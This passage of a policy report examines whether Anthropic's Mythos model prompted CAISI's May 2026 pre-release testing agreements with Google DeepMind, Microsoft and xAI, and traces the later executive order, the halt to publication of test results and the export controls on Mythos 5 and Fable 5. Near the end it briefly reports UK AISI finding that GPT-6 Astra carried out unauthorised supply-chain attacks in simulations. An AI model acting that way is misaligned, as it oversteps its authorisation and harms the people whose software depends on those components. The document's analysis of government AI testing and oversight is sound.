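Mythos might instead have brought forward agreements that were coming anyway. If so, dated drafts or emails would show the talks speeding up in the spring. Mythos might also have changed what the companies agreed to, which anyone with drafts from before and after Mythos could check.

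In the weakest version of the causal claim, the agreements were almost finished by early April, and Mythos affected only how the government announced them and how journalists reported them. Signing dates would largely settle this, but NIST gave only the date of its announcement.

None of these records is public. What remains is circumstantial evidence, and it bears on the four possibilities very differently.

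### Whether the agreements would have happened anyway

The most useful date would be the start of the talks, but NIST and Microsoft did not give it in their statements, and Reuters, CNN, Axios, Bloomberg and Nextgov/FCW did not report it. *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* (Burg, 2026) reports that Tom Lue, a vice president at Google DeepMind, confirmed his company's agreement on LinkedIn, but its account of the post gives no date for the talks either.

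The amount of work suggests that negotiations began before 7 April. By 5 May CAISI had settled terms with three new partners and revised its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, while also changing directors. Four weeks would be quick for a government office dealing with five companies' lawyers, especially on terms that cover classified testing. It would still be possible, because the agreements were voluntary, CAISI had the 2024 memoranda to work from, and Anthropic had been warning officials about Mythos since March.

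CAISI also had reasons to seek these agreements that were unrelated to Mythos. Its job under the Action Plan included testing frontier models with their developers, and before Mythos came out, the administration had asked Congress for more testing money.

If CAISI was already testing the three companies' models, the agreements mostly formalised existing work, and Mythos could hardly have been essential to them. The public record is patchy. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (November 2025), a comparison of companies' practices by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, listed CAISI among the testers of OpenAI's GPT-5 but not of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or xAI's Grok 4. However, Google and xAI had not named their outside testers, and the comparison does not cover Microsoft as a developer.

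Google had described its testers as including civil society and commercial organisations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), also from November, calls them "specialist independent groups". The following month Google DeepMind (2025) named three private groups, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, and added "and more".

CAISI's absence from the Future of Life Institute's entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is weak evidence that it was not involved, because Google did not always name government testers. The entry also omits UK AISI, although Fortune (2025) reported that the institute was testing Google DeepMind's models under a voluntary agreement by December 2025. CAISI could have been left out for the same reason.

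Google was used to the kind of testing that CAISI does. Outside evaluators had tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades, for radiological and nuclear weapons. Google also already had an agreement with the British government, so one with the American government would have been a fairly small step.

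xAI was letting outsiders test its models before Mythos became public, though its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November, mentions only the company's own tests. At the end of December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) stated that the company worked with "a variety of governmental bodies" on the risk of malicious use. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which by coincidence has the same date as the Mythos announcement, reports that unnamed outside evaluators had tested an early version, with a focus on catastrophic risk. CAISI may have been one of the governmental bodies or one of the evaluators, but neither model card shows that it was.

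Nextgov/FCW described the three companies' agreements as a "renegotiated deal", which would mean that all three already had agreements. This is probably a misreading, because NIST called these agreements new, and the ones it had renegotiated were its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Microsoft also called its agreement new, but it wrote of "new and expanded partnerships" with the American and British governments, so there may have been some earlier cooperation. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, had also done similar work as one of the outside testers of GPT-5 listed by the Future of Life Institute.

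Microsoft's parallel agreement with UK AISI suggests planning, since it is hard to imagine two governments and a company improvising a joint announcement. People who doubt that Mythos mattered often find this the most persuasive evidence. The UK agreement also shows that pressure from the Trump administration cannot be the whole explanation, because the White House could not make Microsoft sign with the British. But Mythos could still have been a cause, since it had also worried officials in Britain and elsewhere, and the UK agreement does not show when either negotiation began.

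NIST's silence about Mythos is even weaker evidence. The government was fighting Anthropic in court, so its officials had little wish to credit the company's product with changing federal policy. A technical agency would also normally justify an agreement by citing its instructions, as NIST did here. Its closest reference to current events was Fall's remark that the work was growing "at a critical moment", which could refer to Mythos or to many other developments in AI that spring.

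Given this evidence, there would probably have been some agreements even without Mythos. The evidence is strongest for Google, which already had a similar arrangement with Britain, and weakest for xAI, whose earlier dealings with governments are known only from one vague phrase.

### Whether Mythos brought them forward

The policy of testing models with their developers had been in place since 23 July 2025, when the White House published the Action Plan. CAISI announced no new partners among American developers for the next 258 days. Anthropic then announced Mythos Preview, and CAISI announced three new partners 28 days later. Because the policy was already in place, it cannot by itself explain why the agreements came in May.

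The agreements came 286 days after the plan and 28 days after Mythos. As a rough estimate, if CAISI had been equally likely to announce them on any of those 286 days, the chance of the announcement coming after Mythos would have been 28 ÷ 286, or about 10%. CAISI announced the agreements with all three companies together, so their timing should be counted as a single coincidence.

The chance that Mythos played a part depends on more than the 10% chance of coincidence. It also depends on how plausible such an influence was beforehand and how likely it was to produce agreements within 28 days, so it is not simply 90%. Suppose someone thought beforehand that an event like Mythos had a one-in-four chance of hurrying the agreements along, and a 60% chance of producing them within 28 days if it did. In 400 imaginary versions of that year, Mythos would have an influence in 100, and 60 of those would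 have agreements within 28 days. About 29 of the other 300 would have them by chance. Mythos would therefore have had an influence in 60 of the roughly 89 versions with agreements within 28 days, or 67%.

Someone who started with one in ten instead of one in four would end up at about 40%. Both starting figures and the 60% are invented, and the example shows only how far the timing should move a person. Either person should come to think a link considerably more likely, but neither should be close to certain.

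The calculation also assumes that the announcement was equally likely on every day, which is doubtful. Agreements take time to negotiate, so CAISI was less likely to announce them in August 2025 than in the following spring. If no agreement could have been ready in the first six months, only 102 days remain, and the chance of coincidence rises to about 27%. The person who began at one in four would then end at 42% instead of 67%.

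The estimate also depends on the starting date. Fortune revealed the model on 26 March, 40 days before the agreements, and Anthropic was warning officials by the end of that month. Counting from the leak raises the chance of coincidence from 10% to 14%, but it also makes influence more plausible because officials and companies had more time to react.

Other events happened even closer to the agreements. The Commerce Department had confirmed Fall as CAISI's director about 12 days earlier, and the same arithmetic gives only a 4% chance that this timing was a coincidence. A new director might well want to finish and announce pending work. The New York Times report on vetting appeared the day before the agreements. We cannot tell from timing alone which of these explanations is right, and more than one may be.

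If Mythos hurried the companies, it most plausibly did so through the plans for vetting. A developer that thought the White House might soon require a review before release had reason to show that voluntary testing worked. On 5 May Axios, citing sources at the leading AI companies, wrote that the companies recognised a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". This is the closest thing in the public record to an account of their motives.

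But Axios was describing the companies' cooperation with the White House's new effort, and it reported the Commerce Department's agreements separately, with the word "meanwhile". The companies might well have had the same motive in both cases, but the sources, as reported, were not explaining why Google, Microsoft or xAI had signed with CAISI.

The dates are also a problem. White House officials briefed Google on the early plans only in the last week of April, so Google would have had about a week to respond. That is enough time to sign a nearly finished agreement, but probably not to negotiate one from scratch. Axios did not list Microsoft or xAI among the companies briefed, though they may have heard of the plans another way.

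Officials had been applying pressure for longer than that. The heads of Microsoft and Google's parent company were on the call with Vance and Bessent, and by one account so was Elon Musk of xAI. All three executives may therefore have heard directly from the vice president that he expected their companies to help.

Some of this pressure would have existed without Mythos, because the White House's cyber office had started on its security framework before the model became public. But Axios described the administration as rethinking its hard line against AI safety measures "in a post-Mythos world", and CNN also partly attributed the planned review to Mythos.

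Engadget attributes the companies' willingness to sign to an order that Trump signed on the day he announced the Action Plan. The order barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that favour "ideological dogmas". Engadget argues that this created an ideological test, that Anthropic later failed it in its feud with the Pentagon, and that most companies chose to sign deals with the government rather than face such tests. Fear of being tested may have made them more eager to please in general, but it doesn't explain this agreement well. Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon was about how the military could use Claude, not about testing, and the testing agreement Anthropic already had with CAISI did not protect it.

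Google and Microsoft had another reason to take Mythos seriously, because Project Glasswing let their engineers see what it could do. The companies could expect that their own models might soon be able to do the same, which would be a good reason to want the government's specialists to examine those models early.

However, being a Glasswing launch partner does not predict very well whether a company signed. Amazon and Nvidia also develop AI models and were launch partners, but neither was part of the May announcement. That may be because CAISI approached the developers with the strongest models first. xAI signed even though it was not a launch partner.

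xAI does not seem to have been alarmed by its own model either. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI reported that the model solved 53% of the challenges in CyBench, a set of capture-the-flag tests. It concluded that the model did not substantially increase cybersecurity risk because it was no better than the best existing models. If Mythos influenced xAI, it was probably through pressure from the US government or expectations about later versions of Grok.

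Mythos probably brought the agreements forward, though it is unclear by how much. The timing fits, the plans for vetting are a plausible motive, and this could be true even if CAISI had done some of the work before April. A dated email showing that the companies had agreed before Mythos to sign in early May would be enough to disprove it.

### Whether Mythos changed the terms

There is much less evidence that Mythos changed what the companies agreed to. NIST's announcement refers to national security risks in general and does not contain the word "cyber", though one might expect it to emphasise hacking if officials had rewritten the agreements in response to a hacking model. The Action Plan had been more explicit about cyberattacks.

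AI companies had also already given outside testers models with weakened safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI had told it by November 2025 that outside evaluators had received a "helpful-only" model, one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and had kept it for more than five weeks. OpenAI had given its testers the same kind of access. Google had switched off the filters around Gemini 2.5 Pro but, as far as the comparison shows, had not supplied a model without refusal training.

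Mythos is more likely to explain the provision for classified testing, because Lutnick had asked CAISI in 2025 to lead unclassified evaluations. A model that can break into networks gives officials a reason to want tests that draw on secret knowledge of foreign hackers. But officials would also want classified tests of whether models can help with nuclear or biological weapons, and CAISI had been working with the agencies that hold the relevant secrets since 2024.

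NIST also wrote that the agreements were drafted with the flexibility "to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". That could be a response to Mythos, whose abilities had surprised many officials. It could just as easily be a standard clause for an agreement about a technology that changes every few months. There is no way to tell without the earlier drafts, but the published terms can all be explained without Mythos.

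### The announcement and the news coverage

Mythos affected how journalists presented the agreements. CNN opened its story by reporting that the companies would share unreleased models "to curb cybersecurity threats", and attributed this to NIST, which had given a much broader purpose. Microsoft listed AI-driven cyberattacks among the risks that testing could help with, but also wrote about public safety and whether its systems worked as intended. A month earlier, a reporter reading the same texts would probably have written about the government's AI policy and its competition with China.

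It is harder to say whether Mythos affected the government's choice of date. The announcement came the day after news that the White House was thinking about vetting models, and it showed that a voluntary system already existed and was growing. This suited companies that wanted to avoid compulsory reviews, and it suited CAISI at a time when the White House was considering giving some of the testing to the Pentagon. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was "the right institutional home" for the work and praised its voluntary approach.

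None of this shows that officials timed the announcement for effect. Microsoft had to coordinate its statement with two governments, so an overnight decision is unlikely. If Mythos influenced only the publicity, the agreements must also have been almost finished before the alarm began. That is possible, but there is no more evidence for it than for the claim that CAISI had not started work on them.

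## The removed announcement and the June executive order

### The comparison with drug approval

On 6 May, the day after CAISI announced the agreements, senior White House adviser Kevin Hassett suggested that a much stricter policy might follow. He told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order to give everyone "a clear roadmap" for new AI models. Models that might create vulnerabilities would go through a process and be released once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", he said, as quoted in Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

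A drug company must normally submit evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and get its approval before selling a new medicine in the United States. CAISI had no comparable power. Hassett made the comparison in a television interview about an order that did not yet exist, so he may not have meant it literally. But The New York Times had reported two days earlier that a formal government review was among the options, and companies had reason to take him seriously.

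The remark caused nearly a day of anxiety in the industry, according to a Politico report retold in Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess*. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, replied within hours from a new account on X. She wrote that on AI and cybersecurity, the president and his administration were "not in the business of picking winners and losers", quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). She promised a strategy that "empowers America's great innovators, not bureaucracy".

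Wiles calmed the industry but left open the possibility of a government review. A review that applied the same rule to every company would not pick winners, and the reported parts of her statement don't address whether there would be one. A senior technology lobbyist told Politico afterwards that "there is no clarity" because factions in the White House wanted different things. David Sacks, who had left his post as the president's AI adviser in March but kept his influence, argued on Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, interprets this to mean that the government should strengthen American computer systems and leave American AI companies alone.

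### The announcement disappears

On Friday 8 May, CAISI took down the web page announcing its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, three days after publishing it. Reuters noticed the following Monday. That afternoon the link led to an error message, "Sorry, we cannot find that page", and later to CAISI's website, according to Rozen in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Spokespeople for the Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

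The Washington Post reported the same day that its sources blamed "sensitivity" in the White House for the removal, as quoted in Uren's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026). CAISI's staff were told to remove the page but not why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The Post linked the removal to a dispute over who should lead the government's evaluations of AI models. ONCD, the White House's cyber office, had a plan that would have given much of CAISI's work to the intelligence agencies, so it had a motive to object to the page. However, nobody has said publicly who gave the order.

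Removing the page did not cancel the agreements. The page was a press release, and the companies' commitments were in separate documents that the government had never published. No official or company announced that an agreement had ended, and CAISI kept operating, as The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* pointed out at the time. Better evidence came on 21 May, when Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) described voluntary testing of leading models by CAISI as already happening.

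White House staff's discomfort with the announcement suggests that the Commerce Department was largely following its own plans. They would have had little reason to object if the White House had pushed CAISI to sign the agreements in response to Mythos. Commerce officials may also have known about the rival plan and hurried to announce their agreements first, in which case alarm over Mythos would have affected the timing through a quarrel between departments. The dates allow this, since ONCD was discussing its framework with companies in late April, but no source reports it.

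### Who should do the testing

ONCD proposed a large centre for evaluating AI models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American spy agencies. Commerce officials opposed it. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, a Post report by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person who called the dispute a "knife fight". The report relies on anonymous sources, as does almost all other coverage of the dispute.

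The dispute was also about how strict the testing should be. Some people in the intelligence agencies and elsewhere wanted to make it mandatory, according to MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), which summarizes the Post's report. Chris McGuire, a former technology official at the National Security Council, told the Post that the administration was "re-litigating everything on AI policy right now".

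CAISI's advantage was that it had already built a set of tests, hired people with advanced degrees in AI, and persuaded five developers to cooperate. Commerce officials argued that companies would be less willing to hand their models to spies, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. The first point is plausible, because a company that sells its model in Europe may not want to tell customers there that the NSA had it first. CAISI also covered more subjects. Uren notes that AI companies worry about biological and chemical weapons too, which are not the NSA's speciality.

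However, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) points out that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to secret information or know the most advanced hacking methods. CAISI also belonged to a department that promotes American business. The Post suggested that intelligence agencies might examine the security risks more strictly.

Those agencies have knowledge that CAISI can get only from them. For example, testers need to know a foreign spy service's methods to find out whether a model can reproduce them. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said on 12 May that the NSA should have the most capable hacking tools and that "it would be insane not to do that", as quoted in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

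Görgen objects to putting intelligence agencies in charge mainly because of their secrecy. The FDA's rules are open to public comment, people can challenge its decisions in court, and its evaluations are public, whereas an intelligence agency classifies its findings by default. He also objects that the NSA would understand what a new model could do before its users did. He is right about accountability, but CAISI differed less from an intelligence agency than his comparison with the FDA implies, because its agreements and most of its evaluations were secret too.

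ONCD had no laboratory, so its case rested on its role as a coordinator. A model that can hack into a bank concerns the Treasury, CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department at once, and somebody has to divide up the work. Congress had created ONCD to replace the White House cybersecurity coordinator, a post the first Trump administration abolished in 2018. But the office had only 85 staff and few powers of its own, and its influence depended on how close its director was to the president, according to *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026). Cairncross had told senators that he lacked a "technical background in cyber".

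Cairncross also disagreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over who was responsible for what. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) cites anonymous officials who said Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure. The quarrels showed why the government needed a coordinator, but ONCD could hardly be a neutral one while it was promoting a plan that favoured one side.

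The three bodies' strengths are mostly complementary, and several people outside the administration said so. Himes wanted the Commerce Department to have a role alongside the NSA. Uren thought the intelligence agencies should contribute where they had expertise but should not "own model assessment entirely". In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI and the NSA work together, after reports that officials had stopped CAISI from publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

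The TRAINS Taskforce already combined CAISI's tests with other agencies' secret knowledge, so the government did not have to choose between them. The agencies were competing to run the process and decide which models were dangerous. Whoever won would also have to protect unreleased models from foreign spies. The Next Web reported that several federal officials, whom it did not name, had publicly cited the risk of spying as a reason not to give the government early access.

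### The draft order and the cancelled signing

Officials spent weeks negotiating the text of an executive order. Companies began receiving details on the evening of Tuesday 19 May, according to *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026). Under the draft, developers could choose to give the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release. The draft did not require FDA-style approval.

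The draft didn't say what officials should do if they found that a model was dangerous. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) quoted sources who warned of this gap the day before the planned signing. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the voluntary system, according to Kahn. Some of the president's supporters wanted a stricter system. Steve Bannon, his former adviser, and more than 60 others signed a letter that week urging Trump to have the government test and approve powerful models before release.

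The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on Thursday 21 May and called it off about three hours beforehand, when some were already on their way. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters, without specifying which. He said the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

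Axios reported that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Earlier in the week, Sacks had told the officials drafting the order that he could accept it, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard*. He then warned Trump that a review could slow American companies, and that a later government could make it compulsory.

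Some people told reporters that the ceremony was postponed because several chief executives could not attend, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). That may have contributed, but Trump's own explanation was about the order's text and closely matched Sacks's argument.

Sacks also argued that the order was unnecessary because companies were already cooperating. According to Frazier, Sacks cited Anthropic's work with the government on Mythos and the developers' testing agreements with CAISI. Two weeks after CAISI announced the new agreements, Sacks, an opponent of regulation, was using such agreements to argue against a more formal system. People at AI companies had described to Axios a wish to avoid stricter measures. Sacks's argument is consistent with that wish, but it does not show that Google, Microsoft or xAI signed for that reason. Anthropic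 and OpenAI, which had the oldest agreements with CAISI, supported the order.

Kahn reports that Musk lobbied against the order, although his company, xAI, had just agreed to let CAISI test its models. Musk may have preferred CAISI to the NSA or disliked the 90-day period, but neither he nor xAI gave a public explanation.

The case against the draft was stronger than the last-minute phone calls might suggest. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) supported the order but acknowledged its drawbacks. A company that waited 90 days to release a model would fall behind a competitor that did not take part. The government might also struggle to keep up, because developers had recently released six models within three months. If officials helped choose which organisations got a model first, everyone else would be less prepared for the attacks it made possible.

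Axios's industry source also said it was unclear whether a company that gave the American government a model for up to 90 days could share it during that time with allied governments that wanted to test it. A long period of exclusive American access might have prevented or delayed the British tests of Mythos Preview.

Frazier and Rozenshtein told critics of the order that cancelling it would not keep the government out of AI. Officials would still get early access to models, but through private arrangements that varied from case to case. The government had already handled Mythos this way. The White House had opposed wider access to the model without citing a published rule, and Kahn notes that it did not examine OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5 as closely. The order might not have replaced such arrangements, since companies would have been free to ignore it.

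### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. It differs very little from the draft reproduced in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The main change shortened the period of early access from 90 days to 30. Sacks now praised the order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The draft contained the same prohibition word for word, so the prohibition cannot be what changed his mind.

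Much of the order, published in full as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about defending computer systems. It gave CISA 30 days to issue binding instructions for protecting civilian agencies' networks. It also required CISA to make it easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, which could include the most capable AI models "where appropriate".

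The Treasury had the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, in consultation with ONCD, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse was meant to prevent duplicated searches for flaws, check that reported flaws were real, and decide which to repair first. These tasks made sense, since checking and repairing flaws was the slow part of the work for Glasswing's partners. It is less obvious why the Treasury should run the clearinghouse. Axios's industry source saw no relevant expertise at the Treasury, and Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the choice may reflect Bessent's large role in the response to Mythos.

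The part on testing gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified set of tests for hacking ability and decide how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would then decide which models qualified, after consulting ONCD, CISA and others.

The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model it was still building would be covered. If the model would be covered, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

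Under the order's text, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, which may be much earlier than its public release. Some news reports, including one in Fortune (2026), described them as a period before public release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April, so if the order had already been in force, the government could have had the model from 8 March. Under the draft's 90 days, it could have had the model from 7 January, before Anthropic released the weaker Claude Opus 4.6.

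Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave officials a model for two days would still comply with the order. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 took 22 days, so a full 30 days would allow serious testing but leave little time to fix what the testers found.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using its testing section to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes two critics who disagreed about what this meant in practice. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and he was right that a company could legally refuse to take part. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, called the voluntarism a "continuing fiction". He was worried about informal pressure, which a ban on licences does not prevent.

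The signed order, like the draft, has no procedure for a model that the testers consider too dangerous to release. It does not name CAISI. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, among others, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and this is the department's only role. The Next Web had reported that the draft would give CAISI a formal mandate, but the leaked text contains no such mandate. CAISI could still help, because the lead agencies were to coordinate with others "as appropriate".

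ONCD did not get what it wanted either, since the order does not mention a centre under the Director of National Intelligence. ONCD kept a consulting role, while the NSA gained the power to decide which models the framework covered.

### How the order differs from the May agreements

The order left CAISI's agreements in place. A developer could take part in both, for instance by giving the same model to CAISI for tests on biological weapons and to the NSA for tests on hacking. The table compares the order with CAISI's 5 May announcement.

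| | May agreements | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Voluntary agreements with named companies; text secret | Published instructions to agencies; voluntary for any developer |
| Who leads | CAISI, with help from other agencies | Treasury, NSA and CISA; Commerce only consulted |
| Risks tested | National security risks in general | Hacking ability |
| Models covered | Not disclosed | Those above a classified threshold, as decided by the NSA's director |
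| Early access | Before public release; length not disclosed | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Testing after release | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Weakened safeguards | Developers "frequently" supply such models | Not mentioned |
| Choice of early users | Not mentioned | Developers and government choose together |
| Power to block a release | None announced | None; mandatory approval ruled out |

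CAISI's agreements cover more kinds of danger than the order and continue after a model is on sale, which makes them more useful for long-term research. The order is more precise about timing. It also clearly applies before a limited release like that of Mythos Preview, which the May agreements may not.

The results of two sets of government hacking tests could also conflict. If CAISI found a model fairly harmless and the NSA put it above the threshold, the NSA's decision would count under the order, but the developer might never learn the reasons because the agencies were to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

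The order also has much more in common with the Mythos affair than the May agreements do. It singles out hacking, provides for early release to trusted partners as in Project Glasswing, and mentions banks and utilities, the organisations officials had worried about most in April. Cai and colleagues also connect the order to Mythos in their reporting on Bessent's part in drafting it. None of these features appears in CAISI's announcement of 5 May, which is further reason to doubt that Mythos had much influence on the terms of the agreements.

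## What became of the testing, June to December 2026

### Whether CAISI tested the three companies' models

CAISI has published no report on a model from Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI since it announced its agreements with them, and its other publications contain no direct evidence that it tested one. On 6 December, NIST's list of CAISI's work had three model assessments from June onwards, covering GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which all come from Chinese companies.

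This silence is only weak evidence that no testing took place. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May and published only a few. At that pace, about two a month, it would have completed around 14 more by December. If it published a similarly small share of those, the public would probably have seen nothing about the new partners' models even if CAISI had tested all of them.

The programme as a whole kept running. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, a recruitment page that uses the unit's new name, still said on 30 September that leading companies worked with the unit voluntarily to evaluate "their most capable models prior to deployment". One team tests unreleased models with the developers, and another manages the partnership agreements. NIST did not name the companies, so it could have meant all five partners or only some of them.

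CAISI's July reports suggest that the two older partners cooperated. The American models in the main GLM-5.2 comparison all came from Anthropic and OpenAI. For the Kimi K3 assessment, the testers again had American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, though NIST did not name the models. CAISI wanted strong models to compare with the Chinese ones, so it may have left Google's and xAI's out of the main GLM-5.2 comparison because it considered them weaker at the time.

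Google had outsiders test its next large model, Gemini 4 Argon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. CAISI covers the first two. But Google was already using private groups for such testing before the May agreements, so external testing alone doesn't indicate that the government was involved.

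In its May statement, Microsoft mentioned "national security–focused evaluations of model capabilities" alongside its research with the American and British governments. Microsoft probably expected such tests, but the public evidence does not show that any took place.

### The halt to publication

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause publication of its model evaluations while the government carried out the executive order of 2 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's report, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies.

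The Journal relied on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the halt, telling the paper only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

According to the Journal, the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The quarrel over who should test models may also have played a part. The Journal called the new order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. It is hard for outsiders to distinguish these motives, because an official who feared that CAISI's reports would help attackers would have given the same instruction as one who wanted a rival office to keep quiet.

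Some secrecy is easy to defend. From a detailed report on an unreleased American model, criminals could learn which safeguards fail, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which company's files are most worth stealing. Tests based on classified knowledge of foreign hackers could give that knowledge away.

But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the government's work. When CAISI published two different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 within a week in July, readers could see how much such scores vary, but they cannot do this when results are secret. A hospital choosing between two AI products also cannot find out which one better resisted CAISI's attempts to hijack it.

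Without government results, anyone comparing developers has to rely largely on what the developers disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, includes a company survey with six questions about external testing before release. The survey is useful, but it relies on companies to describe their own conduct.

Senator Ted Budd argued for openness mainly on competitive grounds. In his letter of 26 June, which his office published, he wrote that CAISI's findings help researchers outside the government and that its work on DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, and sent copies to Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the director of the NSA, among others.

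Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed and that adversaries might steal American technology. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His examples of useful reports were about Chinese models, so the administration could grant much of his request without revealing anything about an American company's unreleased product.

That is roughly what happened, though it is unclear whether Budd's letter contributed. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's report and two weeks before the deadline for the order's classified hacking tests. Reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed.

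The exception for Chinese models fits poorly with a fear of helping attackers. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and CAISI publicly reported that the model would help build exploits. That is probably more useful to a criminal than a score for an American model the criminal cannot get. But outsiders can test an open-weight model themselves, so CAISI revealed little that they could not have discovered. Secrecy protects more before an American model's release, when only its developer and a few chosen testers know what it can do. The exception also suited an administration that wanted to show American models ahead of Chinese ones.

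On 28 September UK AISI published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a component or tool that other people's software depends on. CAISI has given no such public warning about a named American model in its reports since June.

### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

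In early June Anthropic released two successors to Mythos Preview, both based on the same underlying model. It sold Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to vetted users and Fable 5 to everyone. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting both under export controls. The government allowed access only to US citizens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

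Anthropic withdrew both models. It restored access in part on 26 June and in full on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

CAISI could not have done this, because its agreements were voluntary. Export controls are legally binding under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the Commerce Department to require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad. A company that breaks the rules risks heavy fines and criminal charges. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a general rule, as it did with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022.

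The rules also apply inside the United States. If an American company gives controlled technology to a German engineer in New York, the law can treat this as an export to Germany. Online services rarely know their users' citizenship, which probably explains why Anthropic responded to a limit on foreign users by withdrawing the models from everyone. It is less clear whether answering a foreign user's questions counts as exporting a model, because the user receives only the answers and the model stays on the company's servers.

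The executive order of 2 June banned mandatory licences, but the ban did not limit powers the Commerce Department already had under other laws. Within two weeks of the signing, the government had shown that it could still take a model off the market without a licensing system.

The letter is also much better evidence of official alarm about Mythos than the May agreements, because the government singled out the Mythos models and restricted them within days of their release. Officials restricted Fable 5 as well as Mythos 5, which implies that they did not trust the extra safeguards to contain the underlying model. Limiting access to citizens suggests that they were worried mainly about foreign users.

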